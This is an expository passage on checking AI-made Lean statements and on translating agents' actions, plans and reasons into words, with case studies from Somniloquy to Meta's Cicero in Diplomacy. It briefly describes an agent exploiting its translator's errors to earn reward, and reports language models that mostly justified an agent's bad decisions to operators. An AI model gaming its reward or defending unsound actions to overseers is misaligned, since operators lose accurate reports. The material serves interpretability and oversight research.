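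Contributors to the DeepMind collection have corrected 291 unfaithful statements, and *Formal Conjectures* sorts them by cause. In 48% of them, the translation misrepresented the text, for example by leaving out a hypothesis. In another 35%, the translator overlooked how Lean defines something, such as subtraction of natural numbers, where 2 − 3 equals 0. Unstated conventions caused 8%, and most of the rest came from misplaced syntax or errors in the mathematical literature.

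### Testing a statement before trusting it

A proof-search agent can help test the translations it receives. AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove the statements in the DeepMind collection, and when people inspect its successes, they mostly find translation errors. An unexpectedly easy solution to an open problem is therefore a warning sign that the problem may have been mistranslated. In *h1* (2026), a theorem-proving system solved eight targets from the collection, but two of the statements needed correcting first. One used a property of a graph when the conjecture was about the graph's complement.

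This test works best on statements that are false or too easy. An audit of 100 statements from the collection found that 14 were unfaithful, although human reviewers check every contribution. Four of the 14 were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. The other seven were valid problems at least as hard as the originals, so trying to prove them might not have exposed the mismatch.

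Mohammad and Sheikh test a statement through its logical consequences. A language model reads the original theorem and proposes probe statements. Some should follow from the theorem, and others should be too weak to prove it. Lean's automatic tools then try to prove each implication, with a limit of 30 seconds. The swapped version of the extreme value theorem would fail this test because it is so easy to prove on its own that every probe, including those meant to be too weak, implies it.

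The method detected 89.6% of the errors deliberately introduced into a set of translations, with false alarms on 3.0% of the faithful statements. At about the same false-alarm rate, a language-model judge detected 63.3% and trying to prove the statement detected 41.2%. Type-checking detected 11.4% according to the detailed results, though the abstract attributes the 41.2% figure to type-checking.

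However, if a theorem can be proved in Lean, so can the claim that any other statement implies it, because the proof doesn't have to use the other statement. By this standard, all provable theorems are equivalent, whatever they are about. The probes can tell two of them apart only if the search is too weak to prove the theorems outright. Mohammad and Sheikh expect stronger proof search to reduce false alarms, but it could also make this problem worse. Zhang and colleagues applied a stricter test to some of their accepted translations, which also checks that each proof uses the statement it starts from.

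*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) combines language-model judges with two mechanical checks. One of the judges works from a translation of the formal statement back into English. The numerical check evaluates both sides of a formula at sample points. The vacuity check takes a finished proof and replaces the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary one. If the proof still works, the hypotheses probably contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction.

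A theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integral, a function used in optics, prompted the second check. The source lists the zeros in one quarter of the complex plane in order of increasing absolute value. The Lean version assumed a complete list in order of increasing real part, but no such list exists. Its proof was therefore valid but meaningless, and all the language-model judges in the study accepted the theorem.

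The table shows how many wrong statements each method accepted, and how many correct ones it flagged as suspicious, on a set of formulas about special functions and on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems.

| Method | Special functions: wrong accepted | Special functions: correct flagged | ProofNet: wrong accepted | ProofNet: correct flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined checks | 5 of 289 | 45.1% | 14 of 204 | 14.7% |
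| GPT-5.5 as judge | 28 of 289 | 17.6% | 26 of 204 | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | 72 of 289 | 12.1% | 44 of 204 | 0.6% |

The combined checks missed far fewer errors but created much more work for reviewers. The first set also favours the combined checks, because special functions are easy to evaluate numerically and the team developed the method on them. The numerical check can't handle most infinite sums or limits, and it can miss an error in the domain if no sample point reveals it.

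In one case, only the numerical check raised an alarm, because the translation was faithful to a claim that was itself false.

### How far to trust a language model as judge

Zhang and colleagues compared their two judges with three human reviewers on 59 translations by Aristotle, Harmonic's theorem-proving system. The judges' verdict matched the human majority in 54 cases. The majority agreed with 44 of the 46 acceptances but only 10 of the 13 rejections. Pairs of human reviewers agreed in 76 to 91% of cases, so a judge could hardly do much better on this measure. The second judge, Gemini, added little, because across all the systems it also accepted 98.7% of the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted.

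A rejection means less when the translator is better. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects a share f of faithful translations and wrongly accepts a share m of unfaithful ones. If a share e of all the translations is unfaithful, then the share of rejections that are real errors is

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

With f and m both at 10%, 79% of the rejected statements would be wrong if the translator errs 30% of the time, but only 8% would be if it errs 1% of the time. At the 1% error rate, only about 0.1% of the accepted statements would be wrong.

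Something similar happened when Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which are newer than both judges. With one attempt and no tools, 94.3% of Astra's translations and 96.0% of Opus's compiled. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83% of the statements from each model. Opus 5.5 and another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, then reviewed the 54 rejections and found only 4 translation errors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had graded two essentially identical translations 10 and 2.

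These results are encouraging but not conclusive. The reviewing models had missed about one in six of the errors that humans found in earlier translations, and Opus was partly reviewing its own work. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. The textbooks are public, so the statements may have been in both models' training data.

Automatically comparing the structure of two statements is a poor substitute for a language-model judge. Dai and colleagues tried a measure that compares a translation's structure with that of a reference. Its results differed from those of the judge, Claude Opus 4.7, by 7 percentage points on first attempts, but by 26 to 37 points on translations produced with Lean's feedback. In many cases, the translation had the right meaning but a different structure, because the translating model had rewritten it so that it would compile.

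### Proving theorems in ordinary language

A general model can also skip the formal statement and write its proof in ordinary language. Google DeepMind tested such a system at the 2024 Olympiad, and by 2026 the approach was common in research. In *Short proofs in combinatorics, probability and number theory II* (2026), for example, mathematicians began work on one of Paul Erdős's problems by asking two models to solve it.

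General models have also overtaken AlphaProof at writing proofs in Lean. On 100 statements from the DeepMind collection, Claude Opus 5 with Lean tools proved 68% and AlphaProof alone proved 48.7%. AlphaProof Nexus, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro plans the proof and passes parts of it to AlphaProof, proved 66%. AlphaProof ran without the extra training on variations of each problem that it had used at the Olympiad, so it could probably have done better. Still, a separate agent is no longer clearly necessary for writing Lean proofs.

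Skipping the translation into Lean avoids errors in the formal statement, but a model can still misunderstand the question. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), 43.6% of GPT-5.5's 94 failures were strategy errors, a category that includes misreading the problem and trying to prove the wrong thing.

The main loss is the automatic check, because someone now has to read the whole proof. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used expert reviews of 16 proofs from First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research-level mathematics. Only 3 were correct, and the experts found 24 errors in the rest. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), GPT-5.4 was an unreliable reviewer, accepting some invalid proofs and rejecting some valid ones when asked for a direct verdict. A stricter step-by-step method caught all 10 invalid proofs but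 also rejected 3 of the 11 valid ones. Both tests were small, and models have improved since.

Researchers can get some of both benefits by finding a proof in ordinary language and formalizing it afterwards. The system in *LeanMarathon* (2026) formalized seven theorems from two papers on Erdős problems, whose results came partly from Gemini Deep Think and GPT-5.4 Pro. Lean's kernel then checks the proof, so the reader only has to check that the Lean theorem and its definitions have the right meaning.

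It helps if people have written and checked the formal statement before anyone has a proof. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a set of 68 conjectures, takes 50 of its statements from the DeepMind collection. The other 18 were translated by machine, and one of the researchers reviewed each translation. The collection has also helped to confirm several major results. When OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time, it also released a Lean version, whose theorem matched the one already in the collection except for notation and similar details.

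## Reporting the agent's actions, plans and reasons in words

Most trained agents leave only a record of states and actions, and the person relies on the translator's report to make sense of it. A proof-search program is different, because Lean's kernel can check the proof it returns without a translator's help. A report can cover what the agent did, what it expects to happen, and why it chose as it did. One sentence can cover all three ("I turned the heater down because the room will soon be warm enough"), but each needs different evidence.

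| Kind of report | Heating example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | "The heater went from 1.5 to 0.5 kW at noon" | A log of states and actions, and knowledge of what the entries mean |
| What the agent expects | "The room will be at 20 by two o'clock" | Predictions made by the agent itself |
| Why it chose as it did | "The power dropped because the room was warmer" | The policy, or tests of how it responds when its inputs change |

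### What the heater's log supports

Suppose the controller receives true readings for a morning, and that its log also records the price of electricity. The entries are invented.

| Time | Reading | Electricity price | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 17 °C | low | 1.5 kW |
| 11:00 | 17 °C | low | 1.5 kW |
| 12:00 | 19 °C | high | 0.5 kW |
| 13:00 | 19 °C | high | 0.5 kW |

The translator can tell from the log alone that the power dropped at noon, but not why. The controller might have responded to the warmer room or to the higher price, and both explanations fit every row. A language model could easily pick the price, since saving money is a sensible reason to turn a heater down. That explanation would be false, because the controller's formula, 0.5 × (20 − T), doesn't include the price.

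More rows of data would not separate the effect of price from that of temperature if the two kept changing together. The translator has to read the formula or run a test, such as sending the controller a temperature reading of 17 while the price is high. The controller would set the power to 1.5 kW, as it did when electricity was cheap, which would show that the price makes no difference at that reading. Olson and colleagues use altered game screens for the same kind of test.

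Someone might also ask why the controller aims for 20 degrees. The reason is in the reward function used in training, not in the formula, so the translator can give it only if the developers kept a record of that function.

This controller makes no predictions, because it reacts to the current reading and has no model of the room. The translator could predict the temperature at two o'clock from its own estimate of heat loss, but it should present that prediction as its own, not the controller's.

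### Judging a translation by the beliefs it produces

In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) proposed that a good translation should lead a listener to the same beliefs about the world as the original message. They studied pairs of agents that had learned to cooperate by sending each other vectors. Nobody speaks both this code and English, so there were no example translations to learn from. But agents and people both send messages in particular situations, and those situations can be compared.

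Let z be a message, xₐ the sender's situation and x_b what the listener can already see. A listener who knows how senders use their messages can apply Bayes' rule:

P(xₐ | z, x_b) ∝ P(z | xₐ) × P(xₐ, x_b)

The result is a probability for each situation the sender might be in. To compare z with a possible translation z′, the method calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of beliefs:

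D = Σ P(xₐ | z, x_b) × log [P(xₐ | z, x_b) / P(xₐ | z′, x_b)]

The sum runs over the sender's possible situations. D is zero if the beliefs are identical and grows as they become more different. The method averages D over the contexts in which the messages occur, then picks the phrase with the lowest average.

For example, suppose an agent's message makes a listener 90% sure that a car is approaching. A phrase that makes the listener 80% sure has a divergence of about 0.04, and one that leaves the listener 50% sure has a divergence of about 0.37, so the first phrase is the better translation. A conventional method would choose whichever phrase people use most often in the same situations, even if it is common only because it is vague.

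A translation that preserves beliefs doesn't always produce the best action. Andreas and colleagues imagine a language with a name for each of three shapes, and another that has only the words "few" and "many" for the number of sides. A listener who speaks the second language has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the shape's size. The most accurate translation of "hexagon" is "many", but in their example only "few" guarantees that the listener pulls the correct lever, "large". The researchers chose to preserve beliefs because they wanted people to understand the agents as well as cooperate with them.

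Two reports can also satisfy the criterion equally well but differ in usefulness. Suppose the translator is again sending the heater T − 2, and the room is at 19 degrees. The translator could report "The controller received a reading of 17" or "The room is at 19 degrees". A listener who knows about the subtraction can work out either fact from the other, so both reports lead to the same beliefs, but a listener deciding whether to put on a sweater would still prefer the second. The reports are not equivalent for a listener who doesn't know about the subtraction, who would take the first to mean that the room is at 17.

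So the criterion depends on what the listener knows, and it assumes that the listener draws every available conclusion. It measures accuracy but not relevance or ease of use, so a complete sensor log might score perfectly and still be useless to most people.

Andreas and colleagues proved that accurate beliefs limit how much a translation can harm decisions. If the average divergence is at most D and the listener always picks the best action given their beliefs, the translation lowers expected reward by at most √(2D), on a scale from 0 to 1. With D = 0.02, the loss is at most 0.2. Once D reaches 0.5, the bound is at least 1, so it no longer limits the loss.

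The hardest test was a driving game in which two cars that can't see each other have to cross a junction. The team collected nearly 400 games between people to learn how humans use messages. A simulated human listener then read a message and guessed which of two situations it came from. It was right 77% of the time with human messages, but only 57% with translations of the agents' messages. It scored 50% with random translations and 45% with the conventional method. The method did much better when the agents were naming colours, with the listener scoring slightly higher on the agents' translated messages than on human ones.

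### Translating a plan before the agent carries it out

A report of what the agent expects is most useful while there is still time to stop it. Barker and Leonetti (2026), in *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language*, give the example of a household robot that plans to bring someone a glass of red wine across a new carpet. Their method, Somniloquy, translates such a plan directly from the agent's internal states. It has four parts:

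1. World model: like GenRL, the agent has a world model, which it learns with an existing algorithm called Dreamer. Each internal state combines a memory of earlier events with a description of the present. A plan is a sequence of 16 steps that the policy tries out inside the model.
2. Encoder-decoder: an encoder network turns the sequence of internal states into vectors. A decoder network uses these to write a description one word at a time, taking account of the words already written. Translation programs for human languages often use the same design.
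3. Narrator: for each environment, Barker and Leonetti wrote a set of rules that turns the simulator's true states into a description. During training, the narrator describes stretches of the agent's past experience, and these descriptions serve as the correct translations of the internal states from the same stretches.
4. Training loss: the translation loss is −Σ log P(correct next word), summed over the words of the description. A word that the decoder gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one that it gave 0.1 adds about 2.3. The total loss is the world model's own loss plus 10 times the translation loss.

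The translation loss also adjusts the world model, which makes the agent's internal states easier to describe. But when Barker and Leonetti compared this with a version in which the loss changed only the encoder and decoder, the descriptions were about equally good. In one of the two environments, the agent seemed to earn more reward when the loss also adjusted the world model.

The researchers tested translations by having the agent carry out its plan and comparing Somniloquy's description with the narrator's account of what happened. They used two environments without randomness: Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, and a simulated kitchen where the agent picks up objects. They scored the match with BLEU, which counts shared runs of up to four words and gives 1 for a perfect match. Scores were consistently high in Crafter, and lower and more variable but still good in the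 kitchen. Several other translation measures gave similar results. BLEU is a crude measure here, because a long description that names one wrong object can still score well, even if that object is the one the person cares about.

Comparing one plan with one outcome doesn't work if the environment is random. For this case, Barker and Leonetti built a grid with teleporters that send the agent to one of several places at random. They translated 30 imagined plans from each starting point and counted how often each destination came up. If a teleporter leads to two places with equal probability, about half the descriptions should mention each. The estimated probabilities were somewhat close to the true ones. A translator could use this method to tell a person how uncertain the agent's plan is, which a single description would not show.

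#### Translations as rewards

The same component can also carry requests from a person to the agent. The person states a goal as a phrase, and the agent earns a reward of 1 at the first imagined state where the translation of the plan so far contains that phrase. Barker and Leonetti tested this in a small grid world that never changed, which made the test easy. They first trained a world model on 50,000 random steps without any reward, then trained a separate policy inside the model for each of four goals, such as going to the red key. After 100 updates, all four policies succeeded every time in the real environment, and they learned about as well as policies trained with access to the true reward.

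In a harder environment, the agent might learn to exploit its translator's errors, like the agent that heats the thermometer instead of the room. If Somniloquy wrongly translates some internal state as "went to the red key", a policy trained on its translations will earn a reward for reaching that state, and Somniloquy's translation will still indicate success.

#### What Somniloquy cannot report

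Somniloquy learns its entire vocabulary from the narrator's sentences, so it can describe only what they cover. In the grid world, they covered only which objects the agent went to and whether it moved, so the translations could not include anything else. A robot whose narrator never described the floor could not warn anyone about the carpet, even if its world model represented the carpet perfectly. Human captions or a vision-language model could replace the narrator's rules, but the translations would still omit anything missing from the new descriptions.

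The evaluation also can't separate errors in the world model from errors in the translation. If the agent wrongly expects a door to be open, "I will go through the door" is a faithful report of its plan, but the test counts it as a mistake because the door is closed. A person would want to hear this sentence, since it reveals the agent's error before the agent acts. One possible check is to compare the words with the images Dreamer can reconstruct from its internal states.

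Somniloquy describes what will happen without giving reasons. Barker and Leonetti hope that explanations can build on it. Cicero also reports planned moves in its messages, but to other Diplomacy players, who may be opponents.

### Explaining a game as a human player would

Early systems explained agents in ordinary language without needing any evidence about the policy. *Rationalization* introduced the approach in 2017 to explain an agent's behaviour "as if a human had performed the behavior". Its test case was Frogger, a video game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river.

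In *Learning to Generate Natural Language Rationales for Game Playing Agents* (2018), Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues collected remarks from people who thought aloud as they played, and trained a neural network to produce similar explanations, which they call rationales, for a game-playing agent. Because the method works regardless of how the agent makes its decisions, it is easy to apply to any agent, but a rationale can be convincing and have nothing to do with the agent's real reason. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), which looks back on the project, describes a first phase with only 12 players and 225 explained actions.

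The later, larger study, *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), collected explanations of over 2,000 actions from 60 players. Participants then watched videos of moves in Frogger, each with three rationales: one from the network, one that three researchers had agreed was the best collected, and one chosen at random. They rated, among other things, whether each rationale looked human, justified the action adequately and helped them understand the behaviour. These ratings don't measure whether a rationale is true. The moves in the videos came from human players, so there was no agent's policy for the rationales to match.

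### Giving a language model evidence about the policy

Language models made fluent explanations easy to produce, so later researchers concentrated on giving the models accurate information to work from. Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues say an explanation has to reflect the agent's actual behaviour and the factors in its decisions, and be consistent with how the environment works.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, proposed learning a compact description of the agent's behaviour and letting a language model explain that. The fuller version of this work, *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), has three steps:

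1. Train a decision tree, which chooses an action through a series of simple tests, to imitate the agent. The training also covers situations that the tree's own choices lead to, so that small errors don't accumulate.
2. For the action in question, extract the path through the tree, meaning the tests that led to this action.
3. Put the path into words with a template, and give it to the language model with a description of the environment and a few examples.

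The researchers tried this in a simulated rescue mission, where an engineer clears rubble from a grid of 20 rooms and a medic treats the victims. They wrote the agents' rules themselves, so they knew the true reason for every move. Under the Rescue rules, the agents dealt with rubble and victims as they found them. Under Search, they explored every room first. Under Fixed, they followed a set route and ignored everything else.

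Some moves fit both the Rescue and Search strategies. An expert checked how often GPT-4's explanations identified the right strategy for these ambiguous moves and for moves along the fixed route. Each figure comes from 20 explanations.

| What GPT-4 received | Rescue, ambiguous moves | Search, ambiguous moves | Fixed route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path through the tree | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Sample of states and actions | 60% | 0% | 5% |
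| Neither | 70% | 0% | 0% |

Without the path, GPT-4 assumed that agents on a rescue mission were trying to rescue people, so it was often right under Rescue and almost always wrong otherwise. The sample of states and actions was in effect a log, and like the heater's log, it was consistent with a sensible but false explanation. A newer model might infer more from the log, but no model can recover a distinction that the log doesn't contain.

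Even given the paths, GPT-4 named the strategy behind the ambiguous Search moves correctly 90% of the time but the particular destination only 35% of the time. The tree is also an imitation, so its tests may not be the ones a neural network relies on, even when both choose the same action. The researchers acknowledge that they can't guarantee a match with the real decision process. In the heater example, a tree trained only on the four log entries could split on price just as well as on temperature. The method also needs structured inputs, so it doesn't work directly on images.

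#### Whether better predictions mean a better explanation

Since an agent's true reasons are usually unknown, researchers often test whether an explanation helps people predict what the agent will do next. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, 29 university students watched the agent, guessed its next move, read an explanation and guessed again. The odds of a correct guess were between 4 and 18 times higher with explanations based on the tree than with no explanation, an explanation based on sampled states and actions, or the path in template wording. Explanations by a human expert led to about the same accuracy as those based on the tree, although a study this small could have missed a moderate difference.

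In *Translate Policy to Language*, Yang et al. (2026) trained a language model to explain an agent's decisions. Human and language-model evaluators predicted the agent's true decisions more accurately with these explanations than with explanations from models trained with several other methods.

Prediction is a useful test of an explanation, but a wrong explanation can also predict correctly. Given a sample of states and actions from the fixed route, GPT-4 predicted the next move correctly 65% of the time because it detected that the agent went up and down. It identified the strategy in only 5% of cases and never gave the right reason for the next move. Similarly, someone who believed the price explanation for the heater's log would predict the power correctly until a cold afternoon when electricity was expensive.

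*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) expresses an explanation as conditions on the state that go with particular actions, and measures how well these conditions represent the data and the task. This evaluation at least does not depend on readers' impressions.

In the rescue study, readers' impressions were a poor guide to whether an explanation was accurate. The study counted hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact, and found far fewer in explanations based on the tree. Giving GPT-4 sampled states and actions sometimes produced more hallucinations than giving it nothing, apparently because it was more cautious without information. But when the students marked statements they thought were false, their marks showed no significant relation to the actual errors. They also didn't significantly prefer the tree-based explanations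 to those based on the samples. In interviews, some students said they knew an explanation didn't match the agent's strategy but liked it as much or more anyway, because it could have been true of some other agent.

#### Calculating the answer first

*TalkToAgent* leaves less for the language model to infer. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) built it for a trained controller that runs two pumps and has to keep the water at set levels in two of four connected tanks. GPT-4.1 reads the user's question and chooses a suitable analysis. Ordinary software carries out the analysis, and GPT-4.1 then explains the result. The available analyses answer different questions:

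- Which inputs mattered? The software estimates how much each input contributed to the action. For the heater, this would give all the credit to temperature and none to price.
- What does the agent stand to gain? The software simulates the future and divides the expected reward by time and by source, such as the error in each tank.
- What if it had acted differently? The software runs an alternative in the simulator and compares the results.

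The alternative can be a specific action, a style of behaviour or a whole new policy. For a request such as "more conservative", the software uses

new actionₜ = new actionₜ₋₁ + α × (original actionₜ − new actionₜ₋₁)

with α below 1. If a pump is at 2 volts and the agent would switch it to 4, then α = 0.3 gives 2.6 volts, so the change is more gradual. An α above 1 makes the behaviour more aggressive.

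In one example, the water level in the first tank initially moved the wrong way after its target changed, which looks like a mistake. When the software simulated the opposite pump settings, the first tank improved immediately, but the second tank's level moved further in the wrong direction and overall control got worse. This is good evidence that the agent's action was better than that alternative. It also suggests why training, which penalized errors in both tanks, would have favoured the action. It doesn't prove that the policy compared the two options when it chose.

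GPT-4.1 picked the right analysis for about 97% of 90 test questions. For questions about new policies, it also has to write a program. Because that program may not do what the user asked, GPT-4.1 also checks whether its behaviour matches the request and suggests repairs. In repeated tests with ten requests, the repair step greatly reduced the number of failures. However, the 97% figure covers only the choice of analysis. Kim and colleagues judged the final explanations only by examining examples themselves, and no study has tested whether operators understand them.

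### Summaries of many episodes

People may also want to know how an agent generally behaves. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) had software describe 50 episodes of an agent's behaviour in words, step by step, and asked GPT-4 Turbo to summarize the patterns. Because its summaries varied, the researchers generated ten, converted each to a vector and chose the fifth closest to the average. They found that summaries very close to the average were too general and distant ones too specific.

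They tested the method on seven agents in small grid worlds. Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watched two-minute videos of the agents and wrote their own summaries. On average, SySLLM's summaries covered 81% of the students' points, and the students agreed with 82% of SySLLM's points, with partial matches counting half in both figures. The remaining 18% gives a rough upper limit on hallucinations, because some of those points may have been true but not visible in a short video. (These averages cover six of the agents. The seventh acted at random, and the summary correctly described its behaviour as unstructured instead of inventing a goal.)

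Every student rejected the claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". An episode log can show that the agent turns before it reaches a wall, but it doesn't record how the agent decides, so it can't show whether the agent checks for walls.

In a second study, 192 people compared SySLLM's text with video highlights of the same agents, and 75.5% preferred the text. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026), the later, published version, gives the same figure. But when participants had to pick out the agent that a summary described, the text group did not do significantly better than the video group on any of three questions, though it was significantly more confident on one of them.

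Several participants commented that they valued the text because it told them why the agent acted as it did, which may partly explain the preference. One had noticed the agent turning at random corners and wrote, "The summary explains why." But GPT-4 Turbo had only a record of observations, actions and rewards, so it had no direct evidence of the agent's reasons. A careful translator could describe the pattern ("it usually turns right at a wall") and add that the reason is unknown, though readers might like that report less.

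### Explanations of bad decisions

The studies so far mostly involve agents that do their job well, so a sympathetic explanation is often close to the truth. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) examines what happens when the agent chooses badly. The agent keeps an explicit estimate of electricity demand in Germany, plans a few steps ahead, and raises or lowers generation. At every step, a language model received the previous and current estimates, the latest observation, the forecast and the chosen action, and wrote one sentence explaining the action to an operator.

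Even under normal conditions, the explanations were far from reliable, scoring 72.2% on a measure that combined a checklist, text similarity and a language-model judge. Claude 3 Opus scored 78.0% and GPT-4o scored 66.3%. Gemini's score is missing.

The team then selected 20 bad decisions for each model. A decision counted as bad if it moved generation in the opposite direction to the next change in demand and if the agent's planner had rated an action in the other direction as better. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified 16 of the 20 decisions (80%), and Gemini justified 19 (95%). The 95% confidence intervals run from 58% to 92% for the first two and from 76% to 99% for Gemini, so the results are too close to rank the models on so few cases.

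Typical explanations presented the decision as a way to save money, smooth out demand or follow the forecast. The numbers they cited were correct, so checking for false figures would have found nothing wrong. In further tests with corrupted inputs, the explanations generally stayed fluent and often contained no warning for the operator.

Raval and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their audit, and the 80 to 95% figure comes with several qualifications. The prompt asked the model to explain why the agent chose the action, which presumes the action was right, and told it to focus on practical implications rather than the mathematics. They consider this prompt realistic, but they did not try a neutral question, such as whether the action suited the situation. The models, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, date from 2024, and newer ones may be more willing to object.

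The choice of cases is another problem, because they all came from about eight days of data and the team did not record how it selected them. The team also wrote down its exact definition of a bad decision only after running the experiment. No operators took part in the audit, so it didn't measure whether anyone would have believed the explanations.

A justification can also be faithful. If the agent lowered generation because it forecast a fall in demand, then "the agent followed its forecast" may be an accurate account of a bad decision. The audit measured whether the models defended the action, which matters for oversight, but it did not establish the agent's real reason in each case. A similar problem arises when language models explain their own answers, because a plausible explanation can differ from the process that produced the answer.

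Operators need to know both the agent's reason and whether the decision was sound. Raval and colleagues suggest making the language model compare the chosen action with the next-best one, but they have not tested this. The planner had already scored the alternatives, but the model never received those scores, so it had no direct evidence that the agent had rated another action higher. Changing the prompt alone might therefore not be enough.

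## Keeping messages tied to planned moves in the game of Diplomacy

The language model in the German electricity experiment had to explain each decision after the agent had made it. Developers can instead connect the agent and the language model through a shared intermediate form that the planner can compute and the language model can describe in words. Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, uses an "intent", its developers' term for a set of planned moves for the sender and recipient of a message.

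Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players control European powers just before the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player who holds 18 of them wins. Each turn starts with private conversations between pairs of players, then everyone submits orders at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move, or support another unit, including another player's. Equal forces usually block each other, so players need allies to make progress, but no agreement is binding.

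An agent can't learn to do this well just by playing against copies of itself. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues point out in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that agents trained this way have developed languages that people can't interpret. Even in games without messages, an agent that was superhuman at two-player Diplomacy did poorly with several people because it hadn't learned how human allies expect each other to behave.

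### From messages to moves and back

Cicero repeats the same process every time it sends or receives a message:

1. Predict: a model trained on human games estimates what each player will do, given the board and the conversation so far.
2. Plan: a planner adjusts these predictions for what each player stands to gain, then picks Cicero's best move.
3. Form an intent: Cicero combines its own planned move with a move it would like the other player to make.
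4. Write: a language model with 2.7 billion parameters writes a message based on the intent, the board and the conversation.
5. Filter: a series of checks rejects bad messages.

At the end of the turn, Cicero plays the last move it planned.

In the planning step, each player is assumed to choose a policy π that maximizes

U = u(π) − λ × D(π ‖ τ)

Here u is the expected value of the policy to that player, and τ is the prediction from human games, which depends on the conversation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure Andreas and colleagues used to compare beliefs. The planner works in rounds, giving each action a a probability proportional to

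τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

where Q(a) is the value of the action if everyone else plays as currently predicted. It then averages the results over the rounds. The formula resembles Bayesian goal inference, with τ in the role of the prior.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose England promises to withdraw a fleet. After the promise, τ gives withdrawing a probability of 80% and attacking 20%, but attacking is worth 0.60 to England and withdrawing only 0.50. The predicted chance of withdrawal falls to 60% with λ = 0.1 and to 35% with λ = 0.05. Cicero therefore gives a promise less weight if the sender would gain by breaking it, without classifying the message as honest or deceptive.

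Bakhtin and colleagues show how England's reply changes Cicero's moves in a position where Cicero, playing France, has proposed that the two stop fighting. If England agrees, Cicero predicts with 85% probability that England will retreat, and pulls back its own forces. If England says it can't trust Cicero, Cicero predicts with about 90% probability that England will attack, and attacks as well. If England agrees but asks Cicero to vacate two territories, Cicero withdraws its fleet but keeps its armies in place, because moving them would leave it too vulnerable.

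The other player's half of the intent is a proposal, so it has to be useful to Cicero and believable. According to the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Cicero considers only moves that both the planner and a model that imitates human players rate at least a tenth as likely as the most likely move. From these, it picks the one with the highest value for itself. If Cicero plays Italy and the intent includes Austria supporting its move into Bulgaria, the language model might write, "Could you support me into BUL in return?" The language model doesn't have to determine whether the move is legal or wise.

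The team considered richer intents, such as ones that also set a message's tone or covered other players' moves. These would have been harder to label in human messages and harder for the planner to choose.

One of Cicero's filters uses sixteen classifiers to detect nonsense. It caught 83% of the nonsensical messages in a small test and rejected 53% of everything the language model wrote during tournament games. Another filter rejects messages that make the intended moves seem less likely, and it caught 65% of the messages that experts had marked as contradicting the intent. A third filter estimates how the recipient would respond and rejects messages that would leave Cicero worse off, such as one that tells a player where Cicero is about to attack.

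### Labelling human messages with plans

The language model needed examples of messages paired with intents. The website webDiplomacy.net supplied almost 13 million messages from 40,408 games, but its records show only the orders that players finally submitted. These orders are poor labels for the intent behind a message if the sender was lying or later changed plans.

Bakhtin and colleagues therefore trained another model to predict players' moves from their conversations and used its predictions as labels. To reduce the influence of lies, they removed the 5% of turns that looked most dishonest from its training data. They identified these turns by estimating how likely a player was to start the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn".

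To deal with changes of plan, the researchers hid everything after the message they were labelling and added an invented exchange in which both players write "I've entered those orders." The model therefore predicted what the players would have done if the conversation had ended there in agreement.

The team tested the method on a small set of messages they had labelled by hand. The correct label for "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?", for example, is an order for the army in Munich to move to Burgundy. The method's predicted moves included the correct order 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler version.

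This labelling also affects how honest Cicero is. A lie tends to be labelled with the moves it describes, rather than the moves the liar went on to make, so the language model learns what someone with a given plan would write if they were open about it. But people rarely announce hostile plans, so the model had few examples of what to write when Cicero was about to attack.

### What the intents added

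Two expert players rated messages from three versions of the language model in 126 game situations, before any filtering.

| Language model's input | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| Conversation and board | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% |

The first version had no access to the plan, yet 76% of its messages were consistent with it, presumably because many messages don't conflict with any particular plan. Adding the intent reduced the number of inconsistent messages from 21 to 9. This is a clear improvement, but the sample was small, and both raters were members of the Cicero team who had chosen situations they found interesting. They did not know which version had produced each message.

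Cicero then played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, against 82 people who had not been told that one of their opponents was an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, more than double its opponents' 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Only one player said they suspected it was a bot. Bakhtin and colleagues think the five-minute negotiation periods helped hide its mistakes, which included some messages that contradicted its plans.

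### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

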